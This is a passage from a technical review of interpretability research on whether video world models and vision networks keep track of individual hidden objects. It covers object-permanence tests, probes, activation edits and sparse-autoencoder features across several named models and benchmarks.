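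The tracker's lead of about 2 points over the large probe means little, because McMillen and Yilmaz had to rebuild that probe from its published description, and their version scored 90% overall, below the 96% FloWM's creators reported. The difference in size is also less impressive than it looks, since FloWM uses its grid to draw frames too. But the tracker's memory grows with the number of blocks, while FloWM's grows with the area of the room and the number of directions.

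Both memories failed when blocks moved in ways their designs didn't allow for. McMillen and Yilmaz made a second set of videos, in which some blocks moved diagonally and others moved two cells per step. These are the scores for blocks out of view:

| Memory | Familiar motion | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, original | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
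| Tracker allowing 0 or 1 cell per step | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker also allowing 2 cells per step | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The tracker handles diagonal motion unchanged because it stores a separate speed for each axis. Faster blocks require one more allowed speed, while FloWM's grid-shifting method would require 25 copies. This is the clearest advantage of separate records here, since the tracker can adjust one number for one block. FloWM might do better with stronger training, since the researchers' attempt to reproduce the original model from scratch also fell short.

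The tracker also depends heavily on the allowed speeds. Without them, one pixel of noise reduced its score in the first setting from 93.7% to 47.1%, because small errors in velocity add up while a block is out of sight. FloWM also did better on blocks that had appeared in only one frame, finding 30% of them compared with 0.6% for the tracker. The tracker can't estimate velocity from one frame, but FloWM had apparently learned some cue to the direction of motion.

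Each of these videos contained one block of each colour, so neither memory had to distinguish between blocks that looked the same. FloWM's probes were each trained for a single colour, and the tracker used colour to match each new sighting to a record. The 89% is therefore evidence that FloWM stores where colours are, but it doesn't show whether FloWM represents individual blocks.

An appendix describes runs of the tracker on videos with six to ten blocks in the same six colours, so most videos had at least two blocks of one colour. Even when the tracker used an exact model of how blocks bounce, 16.3% of its matches joined a sighting to a record that another block had started. There is no equivalent figure for videos without repeated colours, and some of the errors may come from the larger number of blocks. But the combination of separate records, accurate positions and a correct model of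 bouncing was not enough to keep each record with its own block. McMillen and Yilmaz did not run FloWM on these videos, so it isn't known whether a grid would do better or worse.

They also replaced the exact bounce with one the tracker learned by reducing its errors in predicted position. They treat this test as a diagnostic because they changed the training objective after seeing early results. Wrong matches rose to between 19% and 26%, compared with 17.5% when the tracker had no bounce at all. A block near a wall may either continue by one cell or go back by one. If the two are equally likely, predicting either one gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting that the block stops gives an error of 1. The tracker therefore learned to stop many records at the wall, where they picked up sightings of other blocks. Even with a record for each object, training to predict positions can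 make a model worse at keeping track of which object is which.

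## Whether a model keeps track of hidden objects and uses what it encodes

If ordinary training gives a world model a record of each car, the record should persist while a bus hides the car, and changing the record should change the frames the model predicts. A model could keep the record without using it, so researchers need evidence both that the record persists and that the model uses it.

### Object permanence in V-JEPA 2

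In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a latent-predictive model. Its encoder turns patches of video into activations, and its predictor estimates the activations of patches that the encoder has not received. The researchers rendered pairs of videos in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Partway through, the ball vanishes in one video but keeps moving in the other. The two videos are identical until then, and afterwards differ only inside the strip that the ball travels along.

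They then hid the strip from that frame onwards and had the predictor fill it in. The encoder doesn't receive the hidden patches for this prediction, so the ball can affect it only if the predictor uses the earlier frames. They also ran the encoder on both complete videos to get activations for the strip with a ball and for the empty strip. A scene counts as "present" if the prediction is closer to the activations with the ball. Each score is the share of 60 scenes that count as present. The scenes have balls of four sizes and up to four moving rectangles as distractors.

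A predictor that fills the strip with plain background will nearly always count as "absent", so 50% is the wrong baseline. The researchers therefore repeated the test without ever drawing a ball. In another control, a ball left the frame exactly when the hiding began. They also copied the encoder's activations from the last visible moment into the later ones, to find the score of a model that kept its last view unchanged.

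The table gives the results for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes. For the box, the time is how long the ball was inside before the box opened.

| Scenes that count as "present" | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, last view copied | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
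| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball, last view copied | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Ball inside a moving box | – | – | 5% | 2% | 0% |

The moving ball disappears from the prediction within 0.27 seconds, which is a single time step for this model. The largest model does little better, with its score falling from 98% to 17%. The models partly keep a stationary ball. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H scores 41% on average, the smallest model 16% and the largest 13%, but copying the last view scores about 97%. A ball inside a closed box almost always disappears from the prediction, even if the box stays still. FloWM did much better on blocks out of view, but its designers had given it a grid that carries the blocks along.

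These percentages hide a weak trace of the ball, because a small change in the prediction can turn "present" into "absent". Xie and Alanwar measure this with

e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two

A positive e means the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. For the moving ball, e fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first step, and this small shift lowered the score from 92% to 0%. For a scene that never had a ball, e was −0.094, so the prediction for the moving ball still differed from the prediction for that scene.

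They also measured where the prediction falls on the line from "absent" (0) to "present" (1). After 0.53 seconds it was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when they never drew a ball and 0.87 for the copied view. The prediction therefore retained about 40% as much of the ball as the copy did ((0.43 − 0.14)/(0.87 − 0.14)). The trace is specific to the ball's expected position, since a ball that had left the frame produced almost no trace. But a system that relies on the prediction would usually treat the strip as empty.

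### Information that the predictor doesn't use

A linear probe on the encoder's activations detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball's radius was only 4 pixels. After a box closed over the ball, a probe on the box's patches still showed whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. But when the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed, and in none after that.

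Xie and Alanwar point out that the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so a patch of the closed box can draw on earlier frames in which the ball was visible. The encoder's result therefore shows that the visible frames contained the information the predictor needed, but not that the encoder maintains a record from one moment to the next.

The predictor may neglect earlier frames because it can fill in the strip from its surroundings. In the main test, the rest of the picture stays visible, and the background around the strip shows fairly well how the strip would look without a ball. When the ball was visible again in the last four frames, the result changed only at the neighbouring time step, from 0% to 15%. The predictor didn't use the ball's reappearance to work out where it had been while hidden.

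V-JEPA 2's original training also differed from this test in that it hid blocks in every frame of a clip, covering about 90% of the picture. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a block in every frame and let the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in view. ViT-H scored 52% one step after the ball went in, and at most 30% later. When they also hid a random 90% of the surroundings, ViT-H scored at least 87% until 1.1 seconds, while the other two sizes still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. ViT-H can evidently use earlier frames when the current ones show little to fill in from.

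After 16,000 more training steps on ordinary video, with the same kind of mask as in its original training, the smallest model kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one. When the training mixture included masks that started partway through a clip, 82% of predictions after 0.8 seconds were closest to a third video in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible, so the model had apparently learned that hidden objects stay still.

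These results are evidence against the strongest forms of two of the three positions. Ordinary training did not reliably produce a lasting record of a hidden object, but further training produced some object permanence in a network without slots. The kind of permanence depended on the masks and videos used in training, though the experiments don't isolate which difference mattered.

### Other kinds of model

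VideoMAE, which reconstructs hidden pixels, did worse than V-JEPA 2. Its large version kept only the largest ball, and only for 0.3 seconds.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts discrete codes for the next part of a video from the earlier parts. Xie and Alanwar took the log probability of the codes for a ball in the opened box and subtracted the log probability of the codes for an empty box. They then subtracted the same difference for a control, so a positive result is evidence of memory. The results are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities.

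| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 nats | +20.7 nats |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 nats | +18.7 nats |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 nats | −2.7 nats |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 nats | −10.3 nats |

Cosmos seems to have encoded that there was a ball somewhere, without tying it to the box that carried it away. In the second control, a ball that had left the scene raised the probability of a ball in the box at least as much as one hidden in the box did. With only the first control, Cosmos would seem to have encoded that the ball was in the moving box.

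The tests with V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos measure whether a model predicts a ball, but not whether it keeps track of which ball it is. A model could score perfectly by encoding only a category and a place, such as "ball, behind here". Adding a second identical ball wouldn't solve this because, as with the red cars, swapping the two out of sight would leave the pixels unchanged. A test of whether a model tracks individual objects needs objects that look the same but later behave differently.

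The evidence also comes from simple rendered scenes with one ball on a single row, and a test with real hands gave a different result. When a person closed a hand over a coin that the researchers had added to the video, the accuracy of a probe on the encoder fell from 75–89% to 56–59%. The encoder itself lost most of the information, so little of it reached the predictor.

### Why IntPhys scores don't measure permanence

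Before tests like these, much of the evidence that video models understand hidden objects came from benchmarks such as IntPhys, by Ronan Riochet and colleagues. IntPhys pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object might disappear, change shape or jump along its path. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so random guessing averages 50%. V-JEPA 2's ViT-H scored 84.2% in Xie and Alanwar's version of the test, even though its predictor loses track of a moving ball almost immediately.

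They next trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. They hid the inside of the opened box during training, so the predictor made a large error if it filled the box with background. Afterwards, it predicted the ball in every test scene, however long the box had been closed, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. Learning about boxes may have improved the score.

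To check this, they trained other copies of the model on variations of the same scenes. They also scored IntPhys in two ways, by giving the model two frames before each prediction and by taking its lowest error over several context lengths.

| Extra training | Ball predicted in closed box | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–17% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Opened box hidden | 100% | 93.3% | 91.4% |
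| Opened box never specially hidden | 0–30% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0–30% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects jump to random places every frame | 0–30% | 88.7% | 91.0% |

The model that never had to fill in an opened box gained as much on IntPhys as the one that did, but it didn't learn to keep the ball in the box. Even training on objects that jumped at random raised the two-frame score by 4.5 points, about half the largest gain. That training can't have taught the model that objects persist, so much of the improvement probably came from practice with simple rendered scenes. The same 3,000 training steps therefore raised both measures for partly different reasons.

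IntPhys also ranks the models differently from the test with a hidden moving ball. In the ball test, the model trained on moving objects kept the ball in 88% of scenes after 1.07 seconds, compared with 58% for the model trained on jumping objects and 18% for the one trained on still objects. On IntPhys, with two frames of context, the model trained on still objects did about as well as the one trained on moving objects. With the other scoring method, the model trained on still objects roughly tied with the one trained on jumping objects. That method failed to reproduce published scores, so its results are only useful for comparing these models with each other.

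An IntPhys score can even fall when a model gets better at tracking a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar trained a model on videos of real hands to distinguish a hand that closed over a coin from one that closed after someone had removed the coin. The model told these cases apart in all of the few test videos from one dataset, but then scored only 27% to 31% on IntPhys.

A high score on the test that hides the ball may come from copying what was last visible, since even the model that trained on jumping objects kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes. The box training may also have taught the model to fill in the ball regardless of whether it is still there. When the last frames of a clip showed that the ball was gone from its path, the model still filled it in for much of the hidden period, in 65% to 100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds.

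Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a more general problem with using prediction error as a measure of surprise. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only over the gap. V-JEPA 2's largest model had a higher average error for stopping in both cases, so the error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the event was possible.

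A single error threshold for separating possible from impossible events classified 80.7% of the gap videos correctly but only 27.1% of the platform videos, an average of 53.9%. In a test on other videos, repeating a single frame often produced a higher error than the original clip, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture. A low error is therefore poor evidence that a model correctly predicted an object's position.

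### Whether predictions depend on what probes find

The second half of the problem is whether the network uses the information that a probe can read. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two models that predict frames of Atari games. IRIS is a token-based model with 16 codes per frame, and DIAMOND is a diffusion model. In the game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Linear probes gave the following R² values at the best layer of each model:

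| Source of activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |

The ball's position is good evidence of learning, because neither the pixels nor an untrained network encoded it in a simple form. The paddle's position is not good evidence, because a linear probe could read it almost perfectly from the pixels. In IRIS, the part that converts frames into codes already reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02.

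Zhang then shifted the activations at one layer of IRIS along the probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predicted codes more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses this direction.

This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any direction that affects the prediction could produce a similar figure. Zhang measured the change in the prediction with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same. For small edits, it usually grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, whatever the edit's direction. If edits of size 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 changed the prediction by 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 units, the correlation would be 0.96. Zhang doesn't compare the probe's direction with random ones, a control that would also have helped with the shuffled binding signal in DINOv2.

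KL divergence also doesn't show whether an edit moves the ball right, moves it left or turns it into noise. A better test would make an edit that should move the ball five pixels to the right, generate the next frame, and measure where the ball appears. The largest ball edits also had very little effect, about one-sixteenth as much as the paddle edits.

Breakout normally has only one ball in play, so the test couldn't have distinguished a representation of that particular ball from a representation of its kind, even if the ball had moved as intended. The probes also worked on Pong, which has two objects of the same kind, the paddles. But each paddle stays on its own side of the screen, so position is enough to tell them apart.

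A probe can also succeed even when the model's predictions soon go wrong. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* compares the activations a model predicts for a future moment with those it computes from the real frames at that moment. The study tested three world models on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. In most cases, a probe's error for positions was 7% or less of the shuffled control's. But when the models learned the cart task from images, their predicted paths drifted from the real ones within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Two of the three models could still earn high rewards, so neither a good probe score nor success at the task was enough to show that a model predicted correctly.

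Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, tested the use of information about hidden objects more directly. They trained small models on lists of each object's position and velocity. In one version, a hidden object's entry contained only its last observed position and a note that it was out of sight. They then removed the directions in the activations that probes associated with object permanence. This affected prediction when objects were fully hidden, but controls such as random directions and directions for other properties gave mixed results, so the effect may not be specific to permanence. Because the input already listed each object separately, the experiment can't show that a model would learn to separate objects itself.

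### What edits to video encoders show

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for information about motion inside V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through. At roughly the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. But the directions in the activations that carried information about motion barely overlapped with those that distinguished possible from impossible videos, so the networks don't seem to use a single representation of an object's motion for every judgement.

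To find out what these readouts depended on, they suppressed attention between nearby patches and moments in those layers. R² for direction of motion fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still photographs hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). This is good evidence that the network uses local comparisons between frames to compute motion, but it doesn't show whether later predictions use the result.

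They also tried to change the encoded direction of motion. Editing activations along one probe's direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, but editing along all the relevant directions at once reduced it to under half a degree. Motion direction took up about 40 to 50 dimensions when it first became readable, which helps explain why the single-probe edit failed. However, the researchers measured success by the motion direction that a probe decoded and didn't generate any video. Pushing activations along the directions that probes read can change the readout even if the network never uses those directions.

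In the layers after direction emerged, it could be read from many patches, not only those on the object. This causes no confusion with one moving ball, but with two balls moving in different ways, the network also has to encode which direction belongs to which ball. Joseph and colleagues found the same pattern across layers when they probed individual objects in videos with several objects, which suggests that some of the information stays attached to each object.

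### Object-centred readouts in video diffusion models

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of probe on three video diffusion models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. One kind averaged activations over the whole picture, and the other averaged only the patches on and just around an object, about 1% to 2% of the total. In videos of a ball flying through the air, the probes had to recover the strength of gravity, which can't be determined from a single frame. For Wan, R² was 0.13 with the whole picture and 0.92 with only the ball's patches. The model had apparently combined information from many frames and stored the result where the ball was.

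The object-centred probes also transferred better to new scenes, which had a different floor, a can instead of a rolling ball, a moved camera, or five colliding balls instead of two. Each probe's direction stayed fixed, and only its scale and offset were adjusted, using ten videos of the new scene. The table gives the median R² for the object's own patches, then for the whole picture.

| Change | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
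|---|---|---|---|
| New floor | 0.88 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| Ball becomes a can | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| New camera angle | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.05 / −0.13 |
| Two balls become five | 0.93 / −0.01 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.32 / −0.07 |

Two of these changes bear on whether speed is encoded separately from category. A probe trained on balls could read the speed of a can, so the code for speed doesn't depend entirely on the kind of object. This required the adjustment, which raised R² for speed from −2.27 to 0.94 for Wan. In the scenes with five balls, which amount to a same-class test, the same probe could read each ball's own speed.

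This is some of the best evidence that a model attaches properties to separate objects of one kind. But the probe was given each ball's position in every frame from the simulator, so it didn't rely on the model to track the balls. The model might store "something moving fast" at one place and "something moving slowly" at another, without linking either to the same ball a second later. The balls also stayed in view, so the experiment didn't test whether the model keeps track of hidden objects.

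Kneifl and colleagues also edited activations while the models were generating videos. They chose 52 random starting points from which each model normally generated a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of generation, they pushed the activations towards those for a ball rolling right. They tracked the ball in the finished video, so this test avoids the main problem with Zhang's measure.

| Videos in which the ball now rolled right | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
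|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards rolling right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Written request to roll right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push in the opposite direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The opposite push was equally strong, so the change to the right wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. But the edits didn't work consistently. The opposite push should have left the ball rolling left, yet the tracking program classified it as doing so in only 77% of videos for Wan, 50% for CogVideoX and 33% for Open-Sora. In the rest, the motion was ambiguous or the program couldn't follow the ball reliably.

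The successful edits used a different direction for each patch at each time. A single direction, averaged over the video and added everywhere, either did nothing or ruined the picture before the ball turned. The edits may therefore have worked partly by specifying where a ball should appear in each frame, rather than only by changing a general code for "moving right". Because the scene had only one ball, the experiment couldn't show whether the model can redirect one ball and leave an identical one alone. The researchers suggest that editing only the patches around an object might help, but say it isn't clear how to follow the object while the model is still generating the video.

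### Objects that look the same but behave differently

Hidden properties such as mass can distinguish objects that look identical. If two pucks look the same but one is heavier, a model can learn which one is heavier only from how they have moved. It then has to keep track of which puck has which mass to predict how each will move when pushed.

In many existing tests, a model can infer the answer from an object's appearance. Kneifl and colleagues linked the mass of each ball to its size, because otherwise no probe could have recovered the mass from the videos. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* describes a preliminary test in which a model's predictions differed between heavy objects, such as a brick and a dumbbell, and light ones, such as a foam cube and an empty paper cup. A model could produce this difference by learning that bricks are hard to move, without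 learning anything about the particular brick in the scene.

*Physion++* (2023) removed much of this shortcut by pairing videos that have different outcomes but look identical in the first frame of the part to predict. An earlier part of each video shows the objects interacting, from which a model can infer their mass, friction, bounciness or softness. The model then has to predict whether two of them will touch, and it needs the earlier part to tell the paired videos apart.

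PokeWorld, which *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) introduced, gives researchers more control. A simulated finger pushes one object around a flat arena. Each episode sets the object's mass, drag and contact stiffness, and no single frame reveals any of them. Each property affects the motion in its own way. Drag, γ, makes a gliding object slow down according to

speed after t seconds = starting speed × exp(−γt)

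Suppose two identical-looking pucks start at 1 metre per second, with drag of 0.5 and 1 per second. After two seconds, the first is moving at 0.37 metres per second and the second at 0.14. Mass determines how much a push changes an object's velocity, while stiffness mainly affects how strong the contact force is and how long it lasts.

The researchers trained models on the right answers to check which signals contain enough information to recover each property. Video of a free glide was enough to recover drag almost exactly. Touch improved the estimates of mass and stiffness, and information about the finger's position and movement also helped with mass. These checks matter because a world model that learns only from video might fail to encode stiffness just because the video barely shows it.

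*Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) uses PokeWorld to study what stays the same across separate encounters with an object. Each combination of mass, drag and stiffness appears in four videos with different starting positions and finger movements. During training, a model can receive another video that shares the object's mass, its mass and drag, or all three properties. Matching all three comes close to recognising the same individual, but two different objects with the same values would count as one because the training defines an object by its properties and not by its history.

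PokeWorld's episodes contain only one object, so they can't test whether a model attaches a property to the wrong one. A version with two identical-looking pucks would test this. The finger could push each puck in view, letting the model learn that one is heavy and the other light. The pucks would then cross behind a screen along paths predictable from their motion, and the finger would push one of them again. A model that encoded both masses but had lost track of which puck was which couldn't reliably predict how far this one would move. Researchers could then swap the activations that seem to encode the two masses and check whether the predicted distances swapped too.

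## Whether sparse features stand for individuals, for objects in general or for categories

Before researchers can swap the activations that mark two identical pucks, they have to find those activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search for them without labels, but there are two reasons to expect it to miss individuals even in a network that tracks them.

First, individuals are rare, so a direction for one particular car would do little to reduce an SAE's total reconstruction error. A collection of 10,000 clips with 16 frames each and 256 patches per frame has about 41 million activations. A car that covers 20 patches in every frame of one clip accounts for 320 of them, or about 0.0008%.

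Second, an SAE encodes each activation separately. A feature's strength therefore depends on one patch at one moment, so no single feature can represent, in general, whether two patches belong to the same object.

However, a network could give each object a temporary mark and reuse the same marks in other scenes. Each mark would then recur often enough for an SAE to learn it. Two patches with the same active mark would belong to the same object, so comparing their features would recover the relation that no single feature can represent. Binding IDs in language models work roughly like this.

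Finding such reusable indexes would refute the claim that SAEs can't find individuals. An index feature would stay active on one car as it moved, stay inactive on an identical car beside it, and be active on a dog or a football in other clips. A feature for "some object is here" would probably be easier to learn, but it would be active on both cars.

A network could also mark objects by location, as some of DINOv2's attention heads seem to do. An SAE would then probably learn separate features for different parts of the picture, and a car would activate different features as it moved. The network might still be tracking the car, though no single feature would represent it throughout.

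### Connections between places in a maze

A relation can become a feature if the network writes it into a single activation. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the path through mazes described in text. The text lists each connection as the coordinates of two neighbouring cells, followed by a semicolon. In the first layer, several attention heads copied information about the two cells to the semicolon. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations after that layer and found features for particular connections, such as the one between cells (1,2) and (1,3).

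One of the two models, nicknamed Terry, had a single feature for each connection. The other, Stan, represented a connection with two features, one that was active for every connection and one for that specific connection. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed, since editing along the direction a probe finds could change both features at once. A model might also represent an object in two parts, one for whether an object is there and one for which object it is.

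Spies and colleagues then switched connection features on or off and checked whether the model planned a path as if the maze had changed. Switching features on usually worked better than switching them off. In Stan, switching them on worked in 35% of cases and switching them off never worked, but the switching-off tests required mazes with more connections than Stan could handle.

This is good evidence that an SAE can find relations that a network uses, but the task is much easier with mazes than with video. A grid of 7 by 7 cells has only 84 pairs of neighbours, and their coordinates identify each pair in the same way in every maze. A clip with 16 frames of 256 patches has about 8.4 million pairs of patches, and the input has no labels for objects, so a video model would have to assign its own indexes to them.

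### Features that flicker in video

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on activations from the image model DINOv2 and the video model VideoMAE. Their main dataset shows people handling objects, and its action labels leave out what the object is, as in "Pushing [something] from left to right". A feature active on whatever someone pushed would therefore be a good candidate for an object feature that doesn't depend on category. Their examples include a feature for flat surfaces and one for pushing something off a table, but the second is active mainly on the hand.

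The features also flickered from frame to frame. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this by correlating each feature's strength in one frame with its strength in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for the SAE's features.

They attribute the drop to the rule that keeps only the 64 strongest features for each patch. If the 64th feature has a strength of 1.01 and the 65th has 1.00, a slight change in lighting can reverse their order. The rule then sets the feature that fell to 65th place to zero, although the scene has hardly changed.

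To reduce the flicker, they added a contrastive term to the training objective. For the sparse code z of patch p in frame t, the term is

−log [ exp(sim(z(t, p), z(t+1, p))/τ) / Σ_q exp(sim(z(t, p), z(t+1, q))/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two codes, and τ sets how sharply the term distinguishes similar codes from dissimilar ones. The term favors codes that give a patch the same features as the patch in the same place one frame later, and different features from other patches. Another change, called Matryoshka grouping, trains a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself.

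| Version, on DINOv2 | Correlation between frames | R² of reconstruction | Accuracy at naming the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.277 | 0.454 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive term | 0.299 | 0.320 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive term and grouping | 0.360 | 0.334 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.462 | 0.281 | 20.0% |

The last version is steadier than the original activations, but this doesn't show that its features follow objects. The contrastive term compares the same place in two frames. If a ball rolls one patch to the right, the term pulls the ball's features towards those of the table it has just uncovered. It also pushes apart the codes of different patches, even if both show the same ball. This training may favour features tied to places over features shared by a whole object. Since the cameras in these clips rarely move, features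 that stay on the background can raise the average steadiness.

Dokme and Vishwanath paired patches at fixed places because they wanted the SAE to describe the network's activations without help from an outside tracker. They suggest that optical flow could supply better pairs. Pairing patches along each object's path would reward features that follow the object, but a feature for "ball" would do that as well as an index for one particular ball. To favor the index, training would also need to push apart the codes of two identical balls.

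The flicker is weak evidence for the original argument, because it affects features for categories too. The reconstruction scores are more relevant. The ordinary SAE accounts for only 45% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and the steadiest version for 28%. If DINOv2 represents individuals, it could easily do so in the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out.

### Features shared by many kinds of object

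Some SAE features are active across categories. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke DINOv2's activations into 32,000 features, trained linear readouts for three tasks and examined which features each readout relied on. The readout that divided a picture into regions relied on boundary features, which were active along the edges of limbs and heads as well as rooflines and domes.

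These boundary features are good evidence that an SAE can find something common to many kinds of object. They also fit Tartaglini and Lepori's finding that some attention heads follow outlines regardless of what the outlines belong to. But if two zebras stand side by side, the same features can be active around both. They may help the network locate where one zebra ends without marking which zebra is which.

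The readout for naming the main object relied on category features. Each class in the ImageNet dataset tended to have two main features. For rabbits, one was active on the rabbit, and the other was active everywhere else in pictures that contained a rabbit. A feature on a patch of grass can therefore carry information about something elsewhere in the picture. As in the mazes, the network encodes a relation in a single activation, so an SAE may still capture it despite processing each patch separately.

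The choice of tasks affects which features stand out. A readout for ImageNet classes will rely on category features, and the region task also used category labels. Adding a readout that had to separate two zebras could show which of the 32,000 features it used and whether the same ones separated two cars.

### Driving and robot models

Representing many kinds of obstacles in a common way would be useful for a driving model, since it usually has to avoid all of them. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained an SAE on a model that plans a car's path from one camera. The SAE's input is a single vector that combines the camera image, the intended route and the car's recent motion, so its 384 features describe the whole situation, and their activity can't be traced to particular image patches as a DINOv2 feature's can.

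Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. But the model receives the route as an input, so this mainly shows that the features retain that information. In a test that recombined the inputs, the picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the route or the car's motion accounted for another 18.5%.

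Gagvani and colleagues then edited the pictures, for example by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs fixed. They directly amplified the features that changed and measured the effect on braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172.

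None of the edits added a vehicle, and the researchers compared features separately for each type of edit. The results therefore don't show whether any one feature responds to a pedestrian, a parked car and a fallen branch. A feature that responded to all three might still represent braking rather than obstacles, because the car must also brake for a red light. Tests with obstacles that the car could steer around without slowing down would help to distinguish these possibilities.

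Robot models provide a different challenge to the argument, because robots often practise with the same objects many times. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained SAEs on seven models that control robots and sorted the features into three types:

- Memorized features are specific to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of movement.
- Reactive features are active in many episodes and describe the current situation, such as the robot grasping something.
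- Predictive features are also active in many episodes, but carry information about later states or actions.

In the activations for the current scene, memorized features made up between 10.3% and 99.4% of the active features, depending on the model, and more than 60% in five of the seven models. Much of an SAE's dictionary can evidently represent things specific to a few recordings. One model, Cosmos Policy, had 12,122 active features for a benchmark of 2,000 episodes, or about six features per episode.

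This weakens the claim that individuals are too rare for an SAE to learn, but it isn't evidence of indexes. The memorized type combines objects with episodes and movements, and Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak. A feature that had memorized a particular mug might also be active on an identical mug next to it, and couldn't be reused for a bowl. Reactive features are more reusable. A feature for grasping may well be active whatever the robot grasps, but it seems to encode the stage of the task rather than the object.

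Mai and colleagues also suggest that predictive features help explain why some models disturb the wrong objects less, but the association isn't consistent. In LingBot-VA, 53.2% of the features in activations for imagined future scenes were predictive, compared with 5.9% in Cosmos Policy. Yet LingBot-VA displaced the wrong objects more, by an average of 0.157 compared with 0.011. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tested LingBot-VA on only one of the benchmark's four sets of tasks, but it gives little reason to think that predictive features single out the right object.

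*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a sparse autoencoder to check a robot's plans, but doesn't train one. If the robot was about to pick up a mug, a mug feature might weaken on the image patches that show the table and strengthen on those that show the arm. That change would be enough to track the mug if it were the only one on the table. If there were two identical mugs, the change would show where the robot expected to lift a mug from, but not whether that mug was the one it had filled earlier.

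### How labels and scores can hide an index

If an SAE did find an index, the clips that activated it most might have nothing visible in common. The index might be on a football in one clip, a dog in another and a mug in a third. Someone naming the feature from these clips would probably call it "objects", or "car" if most of them happened to show cars.

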